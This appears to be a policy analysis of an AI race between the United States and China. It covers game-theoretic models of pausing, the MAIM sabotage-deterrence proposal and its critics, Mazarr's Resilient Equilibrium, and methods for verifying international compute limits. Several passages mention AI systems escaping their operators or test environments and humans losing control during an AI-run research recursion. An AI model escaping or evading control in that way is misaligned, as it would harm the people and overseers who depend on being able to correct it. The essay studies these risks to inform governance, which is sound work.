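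States are also rarely evenly matched. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one state has a lead, and assumes a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the winner raced. If the states are instead evenly matched, the winner takes all, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, the paper's formulas imply that a mutual pause becomes stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each state would pause whatever the other did. When one state is ahead, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because that is its only chance of winning.

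Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but the paper's "pause" is milder than the ban the institute seeks. In the paper's formulas, one of the two states still wins even when both pause, so "pause" describes slow and careful development better than a halt. The paper therefore supports a limit on the pace of development more directly than a treaty to stop it.

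### The case that racing is a mistake even for the winner

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of a race have in mind and changes its payoffs one at a time. At first, a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if only the other races. The paper then lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because such a race raises several risks, including nuclear war, misuse and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Racing is still each state's best choice after this change.

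Next they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring domination. A rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the project. Racing is still never worse than holding back, so their case depends on the last change. They raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would bring its own benefits, such as joint safety research and less risk of war. This produces a trust dilemma, but they assume that the two states would manage to cooperate, not merely refrain from racing.

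Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider that certainty unrealistic, partly because one state's racing helps to cause the other's. Any model in which both sides choose at once is weak here because it leaves out this influence. If visible American restraint made Chinese restraint more likely, r would rise when America held back, and holding back would be worth more than the illustration suggests. They also judged in 2025 that governments were not yet racing to AGI, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and many strong models were openly available. A defense planner would need to recheck that judgment every year.

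### Whether a careful leader could make racing safe

Supporters of a race can accept all these formulas and still argue that a responsible country would have a lower p. If building superintelligence carried a 5 percent risk in American laboratories and a 20 percent risk in Chinese ones, the safest course might be for America to finish first.

Care does lower p, but at the stakes used above, a leader starting from 20 percent would have to cut the risk by more than half before racing alone made sense, and would have to do so while hurrying. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behavior are also of little use if competition prevents a developer from stopping when a model fails them.

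A serious objection is that slower development could also slow safety work, because researchers may need more capable models to learn how to control them, and those models could do some of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this but answer that faster development would not speed up the treaties, laws or negotiations with China needed to address many of the dangers. That seems right, but it leaves open how much slower development would help with the technical problem.

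Better safety methods can even make catastrophe more likely, which Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. In the illustration, suppose p is 12 percent and q is 15 percent. The states are in a trust dilemma and, if they trust each other, neither races and the risk is zero. Now a research advance cuts p to 8 percent and q to 10 percent. Each state would now gain by racing alone, so both race, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent. An agency that funded the advance would have raised the overall risk, even though it made each racing project safer.

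A leader that is far enough ahead may have its own reasons to pause. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms whose capabilities can outpace safety research, with the risk of disaster growing as the gap widens. They find equilibria in which the leader advances a certain distance beyond the safe level and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. A large lead lets the leader wait, so the argument that a careful country must hurry to stay ahead is strongest when its lead is small, which is also when it has the least time to be careful.

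### Leaders who do not share their citizens' risks and rewards

Presidents, party secretaries and their advisers make a state's decisions, and the payoffs may look different to them than to the state as a whole. A president who slows American AI could lose votes at the next election, while a catastrophe might come years later or never. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that such domestic contests can push a government away from its country's long-term interest.

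Leaders may also value winning more than their citizens do. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power as a danger of the race, and it is one for nearly everyone in the country, but the person who would hold that power could see it as a benefit of winning. A commenter on the LessWrong essay suggested that a leader might also hope superintelligence would arrive in time to prevent their own death from old age.

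If W is 10 for the country but 30 for its leader, and C is 100 for both, the country's threshold is 9 percent and the leader's is 23 percent. At a p of 20 percent, the country would gain by holding back if its rival did too, but its leader would still want to race.

The usual answer is that leaders would die in a catastrophe too, which gives them a reason to care about p but does not remove the gap. Career officials may be a partial check, since they stay through several administrations and have less to gain personally from a victory. They can give a president a higher estimate of the danger, but the president can ignore it.

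### If the gains from AI arrive gradually

AI might make armies and economies steadily stronger, as electricity did, without a single breakthrough that decides who wins. Katzke and Futerman reply that rivals could then keep up or catch up, so nobody would need to race to superintelligence to be safe. In the illustration, gradual progress would shrink both W and L. A smaller W lowers the threshold, which helps the case for restraint.

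But gradual progress also means that states give up more by holding back. A defense ministry that gets a more useful model every few months has a steady reason to continue development. The illustration gives both states 0 when they hold back, which leaves out the medicines, revenue and better weapons that they would both forgo. If safe development brought each state a further 10 in such benefits, regardless of which one built the system first, a state would do better by racing against a restrained rival until p reached about 17 percent. Abraham and colleagues found something similar when they let countries collect returns in every round until AGI arrived. Caution was easier to sustain if it brought higher returns in those rounds than haste did, and these interim returns mattered more when AGI was unlikely to arrive soon.

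Repeated choices also help, because each side can respond to what the other has done. In the RAND model, a country may hold back today because it knows cheating would start a permanent race. Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint can survive even when profits rise continuously with capability and there is no final prize. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kinds they compare. At moderate risk both racing and restraint are stable, and at high risk only restraint is. They modeled companies, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

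In their model, restraint is also harder to sustain if developers can hide new capabilities for a time before using them, because a developer that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Security agencies would find it hard to give up this secrecy, since military programs are usually kept secret to gain that kind of lead.

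## Deterring a rival's bid for superintelligence by threat of sabotage

A state that suspects a rival of secretly building a lead may decide to sabotage the rival's project before it succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a deterrence regime based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google and later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor. The paper does not propose that America stop developing AI, since it also calls for staying competitive with China and preventing the uncontrolled spread of AI capabilities.

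### Why a rival's success and its failure are both dangerous

The argument begins with military power. A superintelligent AI could do the work of a huge staff of weapons scientists, and the state that owned it could field new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a response to critics, argues that this speed matters more than any particular weapon and might even allow a state to neutralize a rival's nuclear forces. The rival could not rely on a promise of peaceful use, because nobody could hold the stronger state to it afterward.

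A small lead could become decisive through what the paper calls an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next. American and Chinese models may be only months apart, but the first country to start a recursion might pull far ahead before the other could respond.

People would supervise AI research least during a recursion, when AI systems do the work of improving AI, so they would be more likely to lose control of it. If the project succeeds, its owner can dominate other states, and if its owner loses control, the AI can threaten everyone. A foreign intelligence service does not need to work out which is more likely, because either is a reason to stop the project. This makes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) easier to explain to a security agency than most warnings about loss of control. Officials who find it hard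 to imagine a threat without a foreign enemy can see one in the government behind the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that states can act on this fear through sabotage. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to bury easily. Most laboratories have poor security, and the supply chain for the best chips has a few fragile links.

The response would escalate in steps, starting with espionage, which intelligence services conduct anyway. Covert sabotage would come next, followed by open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centers, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The early steps would show the rival that the threat is serious and give it a chance to stop.

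Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect something like this standoff to develop whether or not anyone plans it, and much of their advice is about keeping it from becoming a war. Rivals would tell each other which activities would provoke a response, and keep talking as the technology changed. They would build data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people. They would learn to distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that only runs a consumer chatbot. Inspections could eventually replace some of the spying. Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect the standoff to last as long as nuclear deterrence has, but they hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

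### Restraint between states that do not trust each other

MAIM only requires a state to believe that its rival would notice and attack a bid for superintelligence, whereas a treaty requires it to believe that the rival will comply.

MAIM does not require the two states to agree about the danger. American officials who were sure they could control a superintelligence would still have a reason to hold back if they expected China to attack the project. MAIM therefore offers a way to encourage restraint when only one government fears losing control, a situation that treaties handle badly.

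The threat of sabotage also avoids the problem Tan finds with shared catastrophe, which deters nobody once a race is under way. Tan's analysis suggests that a penalty imposed only on the racer could still deter, and he proposes legal liability for unsafe deployment. Sabotage would be a much cruder penalty.

MAIM would mainly limit one line of research rather than halt AI development, because Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter the intelligence recursion, in which AI does its own research. That limit would also slow development, since AI-run research would presumably be the fastest way forward. Companies could continue to train and sell models as long as people directed the work. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, who works at a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the hope behind MAIM as the United States and China slowly and safely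 increasing their capabilities together, each under threat from the other.

MAIM requires a state to leave its own AI project vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting AI development so heavily that the rival thinks the state is preparing for a breakout. Delaney adds that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want laboratories to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because China would be more likely to consider physical strikes if it could neither monitor the laboratories nor disrupt them with cyberattacks.

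Accepting vulnerability to sabotage goes against what security agencies normally believe. The Harris brothers treated an American project's exposure to Chinese spies and saboteurs as a defect to fix. Vulnerability also conflicts in practice with the rest of the strategy, because if Chinese intelligence can enter a laboratory, it can steal from it, and criminals may get in too. But states have accepted vulnerability before. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union sharply limited their missile defenses, which left most of their people exposed to the other side's weapons. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

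### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Within weeks, RAND published a critique by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). One of their objections was that the threat of sabotage is not credible. Michael Mazarr later summarized the problem by saying that AI development in each country depends on hundreds of sites, and that neither country could destroy the other's sites without using nuclear weapons.

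Doubts about whether states would carry out the threat are at least as serious. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they allow that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

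History mostly supports the doubters. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites before the first Chinese test in 1964 and decided against it, even though China could not have hit back at American cities.

Cyberattacks are a more plausible threat, since states already carry them out against each other in peacetime. But *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt, argues that they would only delay a project. It notes that even Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. David Abecassis, who wrote the paper, also draws on what he calls a limited sample of war games. In the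 games he had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed development on both sides but never stopped it.

Rehman and colleagues add that threatening to destroy a rival's AI project may give the rival no reason to stop. The rival would lose the project whether it gave it up or had it destroyed, so it might as well race and hope that the attack fails. Deterring it would require threatening a loss greater than the project, and so threatening other things the state values. MIRI considers such threats far more dangerous than threats against the project alone.

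Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. Because MAIM ties the worst threats to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, the rival could also avoid those threats by choosing safer methods. And if it refused every demand for openness and continued through several rounds of sabotage, other states would know its intentions and could decide what to do next.

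The point about safer methods is a good reply to Rehman and colleagues. A state that gives up only the recursion keeps its data centers, its companies and its current models, so it loses much less by complying than by being attacked. The rest of the answer is a large concession. A scheme that slows a determined rival by some months may well be worth having, but it is much less than the standoff that the comparison with mutual assured destruction suggests. Other states would still have to decide whether to go to war, which deterrence was supposed to spare them.

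Delaney has tried to put numbers on the whole argument, with China making the threats and the United States receiving them:

| Premise | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects near-total loss of power if only the United States builds superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

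These probabilities multiply to about 25 percent, which Delaney presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But his second premise already includes a six-month delay, so by his own definitions the chance of such a delay is at least 42 percent, and 25 percent is the chance that the United States also gives way. The remaining 17 percent covers cases in which China attacks, the delay happens and the United States fights on or keeps racing. These are one researcher's guesses, but if they are roughly right, a good share of the cases in which MAIM slows AI would be dangerous.

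Some of Delaney's reasons for doubt do not depend on courage. China might expect to copy American advances quickly enough to avoid falling far behind, and so have no need to attack. Many influential people in China are also skeptical that today's language models lead to superintelligence. And China has issued many "final warnings" on other subjects without following through, so the United States might mistake a serious threat for another bluff.

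### Where to draw the line

A threat works best if the other side knows what would trigger it. Rehman and colleagues saw no obvious threshold for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose setting it at the intelligence recursion, which they describe as a huge fleet of AIs engineering the next generation without human help.

MIRI objects that this threshold comes very late and is blurry. A recursion might be the last stage before superintelligence, so a rival that was slow to notice it would have no time left to act. AI systems also take over research one task at a time, so a state could approach a full recursion in steps too small to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already have begun, given how much engineering work AI coding agents do. A ban on one dangerous ability would also be hard to define, because a model that gets better at ordinary programming usually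 gets better at AI research too.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, recursive AI development would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to act. They also argue that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the limit. Courts also enforce inexact standards, such as laws that require people to act "reasonably". If conversation fails, they argue, the rival will learn from the first acts of sabotage that it has gone too far.

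This partly answers the objection. An ambiguous threat can deter, because a state unsure of the limit may stay well short of it. But the comparison with the electric grid is weaker than it looks. A large blackout is obvious even when people dispute who caused it, whereas two governments could disagree for a year about whether a laboratory had moved from AI-assisted to AI-run research. The laboratory's own managers might not be sure.

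In answering another criticism, Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM does not need attribution, because a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would commit it. That is true of fear in general, but it fits badly with the idea of sabotage as a message. If a training run fails and nobody knows whether China, Russia or a software error was responsible, its managers cannot tell which government objects or what would satisfy it.

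MIRI would put the line much earlier, when a country manufactures advanced chips or gathers enough of them in one place to train a frontier model. Factories and large data centers are easier to detect than a change in who does the research, and an early line leaves time for a response. The drawback is that it would prevent advanced AI altogether, including much that is useful. In effect, MIRI wants the threat to enforce a halt. Abecassis also co-wrote, with Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes to stop dangerous advances by treaty while leaving current safe uses alone.

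A red line set earlier in development is easier to monitor, but the threat to enforce it is harder to believe. A president might risk a conflict to stop a rival on the verge of superintelligence, but seems much less likely to risk one over a large data center that may end up answering customers' questions. Hendrycks and Khoja accept earlier lines in principle, once inspections exist to support them. MIRI calls this circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening to attack a rival that crosses a line, but they need inspections to tell whether a rival has crossed it. The best reply open to Hendrycks and Khoja is that states would begin with espionage and gradually add inspections, which makes the approach heavily dependent on what spies can see.

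### What a rival can see

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that rival states cannot see enough of each other's AI development. MAIM relies mainly on monitoring computing power, chips and data centers, which are visible from outside but do not reveal what a laboratory has learned to do with them. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. Or a Chinese laboratory might find a better method that no satellite could detect.

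The second mistake has a mild precedent. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed with much less money and hardware than comparable American ones. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Intelligence services had good reason to follow China's best laboratories, but they do not seem to have warned their leaders about DeepSeek's progress.

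Better algorithms make progress harder to see. They leave no physical trace, and a few researchers can keep them secret. They also reduce the number of chips needed for a given level of ability, so the chip count becomes a less reliable measure of progress every year. MIRI adds that developers can improve a model considerably after training, often in ways they did not expect, so even an honest report on a finished model may soon be out of date.

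AI-led research would probably make the purpose of a rival's project much harder to see, but not its size. A large recursion would need a great deal of computing power, which somebody could notice, and Hendrycks has said he expects one to be discernible. But thousands of AI agents running experiments use the same kinds of chips, in the same kinds of buildings, as agents that handle insurance claims. There would also be fewer human scientists to watch. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests monitoring what a rival's scientists are doing, and intelligence services have long relied on people who talk, defect or suddenly stop publishing.

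Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms if real bids for superintelligence are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 out of every 1,000 large foreign AI projects are attempting a recursion, and that an intelligence service recognizes nine in ten of these but wrongly raises the alarm over one in twenty of the others. It would raise 45 correct alarms and about 48 false ones, so a president who attacked after every alarm would attack a harmless project more than half the time. The service could do better by checking again before it reported, but Arnold argues that a fast recursion might not leave time for a second look.

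American and Chinese intelligence services would also have different access to each other's programs. Arnold thinks Western laboratories are easier to infiltrate, while leading Chinese companies publish many of their models, which anyone can study. Either government could spread false information to make its program look less advanced. And a spy who gets close enough to judge a rival's progress can usually steal from it, so the rival cannot assume that the spying is meant only to keep the peace.

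Hendrycks and Khoja's response is weakest on the objection about poor visibility. They answer that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least includes proposals for improving it. They are right about the danger, but poor visibility is a bigger problem for MAIM than for strategies that don't require states to decide when to attack.

### A standoff on a hair trigger

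Rehman and colleagues' most alarming objection is that a credible threat of sabotage would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia, knowing that waiting too long could be fatal, because a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could presumably prevent the attack. Arnold describes how this balance might fail. One side thinks that the other suspects it of being close to superintelligence and will therefore attack, so it attacks first, even if its own project is nowhere near.

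Hendrycks and Khoja say the critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that states that fear a rival's superintelligence will consider attacking whether or not a doctrine exists, and that without one they will do so with no agreed steps and no habit of talking to each other. They add that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might turn to outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leaders' models.

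This reply is reasonable, and Rendall and colleagues also note that states have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. But a doctrine also changes behavior, because agencies would have to prepare attacks in advance to make the threat credible. If the other side discovered the preparations, it could not know whether they were meant to deter or to be used. Such a misunderstanding between the United States and China could start a war over Taiwan, which China claims and which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

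Rendall and colleagues suggest that the danger may be low for now because most policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are inclined to treat it as science fiction, so they are unlikely to go to war over it. This is a problem for MAIM, because a threat to attack a project works only if officials on both sides take superintelligence seriously, and those officials would also be the most tempted to build it first.

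### What nuclear deterrence relied on

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Hendrycks and Khoja say they use the parallel mainly to teach the idea, and that it is unfair to test MAIM against every assumption behind MAD.

Under MAD, a state retaliates after it is attacked, and a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else. Under MAIM, a state attacks because it believes a rival is about to become too strong. MAD also required each side to protect its weapons so that enough would survive a first strike to destroy the attacker, whereas MAIM requires each side to leave its most valuable AI projects unprotected.

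In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr concludes that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. On his account, peace depended on secure retaliation. Leaders could wait in a crisis because their submarines and hidden missiles would still be there the next day. Both governments did develop weapons and plans for striking first, but he argues that senior leaders always understood that a large attack would be futile. Under MAIM, however, a leader who waits may lose the ability to respond at all.

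Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that superintelligence creates this situation. If it can disarm a nuclear power, secure retaliation no longer exists, and preferring the older system cannot restore it. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. James Fearon, who contributed to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that nuclear states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Delaney agrees that an early superintelligence would probably leave some weapons usable, perhaps dozens of warheads. If they are right, a state that falls behind in AI could still protect itself with its existing weapons and would have much less reason to sabotage a rival.

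That is reassuring about war between states, but it doesn't address the risk of losing control of an AI. Nuclear weapons deter governments by threatening their cities, and it is unclear what an escaped AI would have to lose or where a state would aim its weapons. MAIM at least treats the two dangers together, and someone convinced by Fearon could still want a way to stop a reckless foreign project.

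### Resilient Equilibrium

In 2026 Mazarr proposed an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. He thinks MAIM is designed for an unlikely scenario, in which one state reaches superintelligence in a single leap. He expects many smaller steps instead. AI would improve at different rates in different fields, and its discoveries would still have to pass through laboratories and factories before they changed the balance of power, so neither side would face a moment when it had to attack or submit.

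What he fears more is an accumulation of separate disasters. Someone might use AI to make a pathogen or to attack a power grid, or a model might escape its operators and do serious harm. Few of these would come from another great power, and bombing Chinese data centers would not prevent them. His strategy has four parts:

1. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and would show restraint in how they used new AI capabilities. They might also cooperate against dangers they share, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism.
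2. The United States would collect far more intelligence on foreign AI, and would build ways to detect misuse and loss of control.
3. It would continue to invest in AI, to avoid falling decisively behind.
4. It would make both its AI industry and its society harder to cripple. Mazarr considers this the most important part, and it includes better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, disaster recovery and work on aligning and controlling AI.

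Mazarr admits that promises alone would not achieve much while the two governments trust each other so little. The other three parts are meant to reassure each side that it could survive the other breaking its promises.

This strategy calls for restraint in attacks but does not limit what either country may build, and its third part requires more development. Mazarr does mention voluntary restraint in the use of AI, but nothing in the strategy would stop a laboratory that wanted to begin an intelligence recursion. An official who believed that loss of control was a real and growing danger could still adopt the whole strategy, and would respond to that danger by preparing to absorb the damage.

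Whether resilience is enough depends on how bad a loss of control could be. It is a sensible answer if people can eventually contain the harm, even great harm, but hardly one if the loss of control is permanent. If Mazarr is wrong that progress will be gradual, the United States would have promised not to attack a project just when MAIM's supporters would most want an attack.

Unlike MAIM, which accepts vulnerability to keep AI projects visible, Resilient Equilibrium mostly favors protection over visibility. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI system to protect them from attack, but he also wants openness and mutual awareness. These goals conflict, because every data center the United States conceals gives Chinese intelligence one more thing to worry about.

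Other RAND work from 2026 has moved in the same direction. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also borrows from the nuclear rivalry, and recommends a more resilient AI industry and better defenses against an enemy's AI-enabled forces. It says outright that it is not a strategy for "restricting the pace of progress". Karl Mueller, its co-author, wrote the original critique with Mazarr and Rehman. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that a country that prevents and survives AI accidents gains an advantage over its competitors. The American military listens to these advisers, who share much of the worry about a reckless race but have put their effort into surviving it.

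### Whether governments have taken up either idea

Mazarr judged in 2026 that neither the United States nor China was thinking in MAIM's terms. American officials assumed their country was ahead and would stay ahead. Chinese experts mostly expected a long competition rather than a sudden defeat, and thought spreading AI through the economy mattered as much as having the best model.

Chinese officials have shown some signs of alarm since then. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security wrote in September that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. In the same period, China's internet regulator warned about frontier models escaping their test environments. Fearing that American AI will help someone hack a power grid does not necessarily mean believing that American superintelligence would end Chinese sovereignty. But the minister's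 warning matters because the minister runs one of the services that would carry out any covert sabotage.

The lack of a declared policy is weaker evidence that governments have not adopted MAIM than it would be for most strategies. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that spying on foreign AI and preparing to disrupt it are ordinary work for intelligence services and cyber commands. Nobody would announce the details. A government could therefore have some of the capabilities MAIM needs without having chosen it as a strategy, but these would not deter a rival that knew nothing of the threat. The promises in Resilient Equilibrium also work only if they are public, though an agency could adopt the proposal's intelligence and resilience measures without making those promises.

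MIRI asked in 2025 why states were not yet visibly using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress, apart from export controls on chips. Governments may not have believed that superintelligence was close, or they may have thought the threats would fail. Delaney observes that if the United States did give in to Chinese pressure, it might say that it was slowing down because of its own safety worries. The official explanation would then be the same whether American security agencies had come to fear loss of control or the country had yielded to threats, so anyone trying to tell which had happened would need other evidence.

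## What agencies would need to check before accepting limits

Before supporting a shared limit on AI, an intelligence chief would want to know how to tell whether China was keeping to it. In the two-state illustration, 20 percent confidence that the rival would comply was enough for a state that feared losing control far more than losing the race, but a state that feared both equally needed about 98 percent. Verification, or checking that a state or company keeps to an agreed limit, is the main way to raise that confidence.

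Intelligence agencies would do much of the checking themselves. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union watched each other with their own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other side's. Intelligence agencies also advise a president on whether they could detect cheating. If an agency says it couldn't, it can do a lot to block a treaty, even if its staff are worried about AI.

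### What each method can see

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that a verifier must establish that a state has described its declared AI work accurately and is doing no undeclared work in known or hidden data centers. They consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which excludes smaller users.

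The natural first step is to count chips. Only a few companies can make the best ones, so governments could track new chips from the factory to the data center. Agencies could use the count to estimate the most a state could train, but it would miss chips bought or smuggled before counting began, and it wouldn't show what any chip is being used for. Tracking new production could start fairly soon, but finding the older chips would take a long time.

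Satellites and power records help with that search, and agencies already have both. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, with their servers and cooling, draw about 14 megawatts, and a site that size needs visible power lines and cooling equipment. But a large factory can use as much electricity, and a data center that trains models looks much like one that serves customers. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

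Inspectors can enter a building, count the chips and compare them with the owner's records. They can visit undeclared sites only if the agreement lets them demand entry at short notice, and they can't tell which model is running by looking at a rack of servers. Nuclear inspectors have decades of practice, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of their tools could be applied to AI. No international body yet has inspectors for AI or the right of entry.

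To record what inspectors cannot see, chips might log their own activity, or separate devices might log the data passing between chips or the power they use. In one version, the operator declares the code, data and results of a training run. A checker reruns randomly chosen segments on trusted chips, compares the results, and uses power meters to check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. If an operator had falsified 5 percent of the segments, for example, rerunning 60 random segments would expose at least one falsified one with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent.

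None of these methods would detect a data center that was never fitted with the devices. They are also not ready. Some security features are already common in chips, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the hardware methods until engineers solve several open problems, such as how to detect data designed to defeat the rerun.

People are the most readily available source. Whistleblowers, interviews and spies could reveal a hidden site, a secret line of research or an intention to cheat, and they require no new technology. How well these sources work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. An agency often cannot show its evidence without exposing its source. Other governments have reason to be wary of accusations backed by evidence they cannot see, since the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that inspectors never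 found.

Baker and colleagues count six largely independent layers of checks, three based on hardware and three on people, and argue that a state would struggle to defeat them all. If three independent checks each missed a violation half the time, all three would miss it only one time in eight. That estimate is probably too hopeful for a determined government, because one that hides a data center will also staff it with people who won't report it.

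*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford, 2025) examines several possible agreements. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, according to a summary from IAPS, the think tank where Delaney works. It still finds that states could check some agreements with existing hardware, though others would need major investment. Whether AI limits can be verified therefore depends on the limit, and an agency would have to ask about the particular one it is considering.

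### Checking without giving away secrets

An inspector with enough access to judge a training run may also learn enough to copy it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal scheme would prove compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets.

The usual proposal is to have computers check compliance instead of human inspectors. Both governments would examine a recording device and attach it to the data center. The recordings would go to a small group of computers that both sides guard, and the only output would be whether the company had stayed under the limit. A Chinese official would learn that an American company had complied, without learning how it trains its models.

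But both sides would have to trust the device. Chinese officials would suspect a hidden flaw in American chips, and American officials would suspect one in Chinese sensors. Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes checking that a finished chip matches its published design. Nobody has yet finished building the methods that would expose the least information, and on-site inspections would expose much more.

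Military data centers make compliance harder to check. If an agreement exempted them, a government could use them to cheat. If it included them, the National Security Agency and the People's Liberation Army would have to accept a rival's monitoring equipment in some of their most secret buildings. The agencies advising on the agreement would therefore be protecting their own secrets as well as the country's.

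The objection that inspections would reveal secrets is weaker than it sounds. Laboratories are already exposed to spies, so agencies would need to estimate how much more inspectors would learn. A stolen training method is also less useful under a halt, when nobody may use it at scale, than under a limit on pace, when it could help a rival catch up. It would become valuable again if the halt collapsed.

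### A halt on paper

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty of November 2025 shows what a security agency would need to check if governments chose the strongest form of restraint. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pact between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

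The main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | Free |

The ceiling is less than a twentieth of the compute estimated to have been used to train GPT-4. It is this low because nobody knows how large a training run would be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues think setting the ceiling too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

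Intelligence and law enforcement agencies would help find the world's AI chips, and owners would have to move them into monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to complete a training run of the prohibited size. They could complete one large enough to require approval in about 18 days, so the chip limit alone does not enforce that lower threshold. A hundred such clusters working together could in principle reach the prohibited size in 18 days too, though exchanging data over long distances would slow them down, so agencies would have to look for networks of small sites as well as large buildings.

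Because better training methods would gradually make the cap less effective, the draft also bans research that advances toward superintelligence or would undermine the checks. This ban is the hardest part to police because the research can happen on a whiteboard, and the draft relies largely on interviews and whistleblowers to find it.

States that refused to cooperate would face export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, the coalition could disrupt a dangerous project. This brings back the threat of sabotage, which still depends on how much a rival can see. But inspectors would have given the coalition better grounds for acting, and the target would be breaking a published rule.

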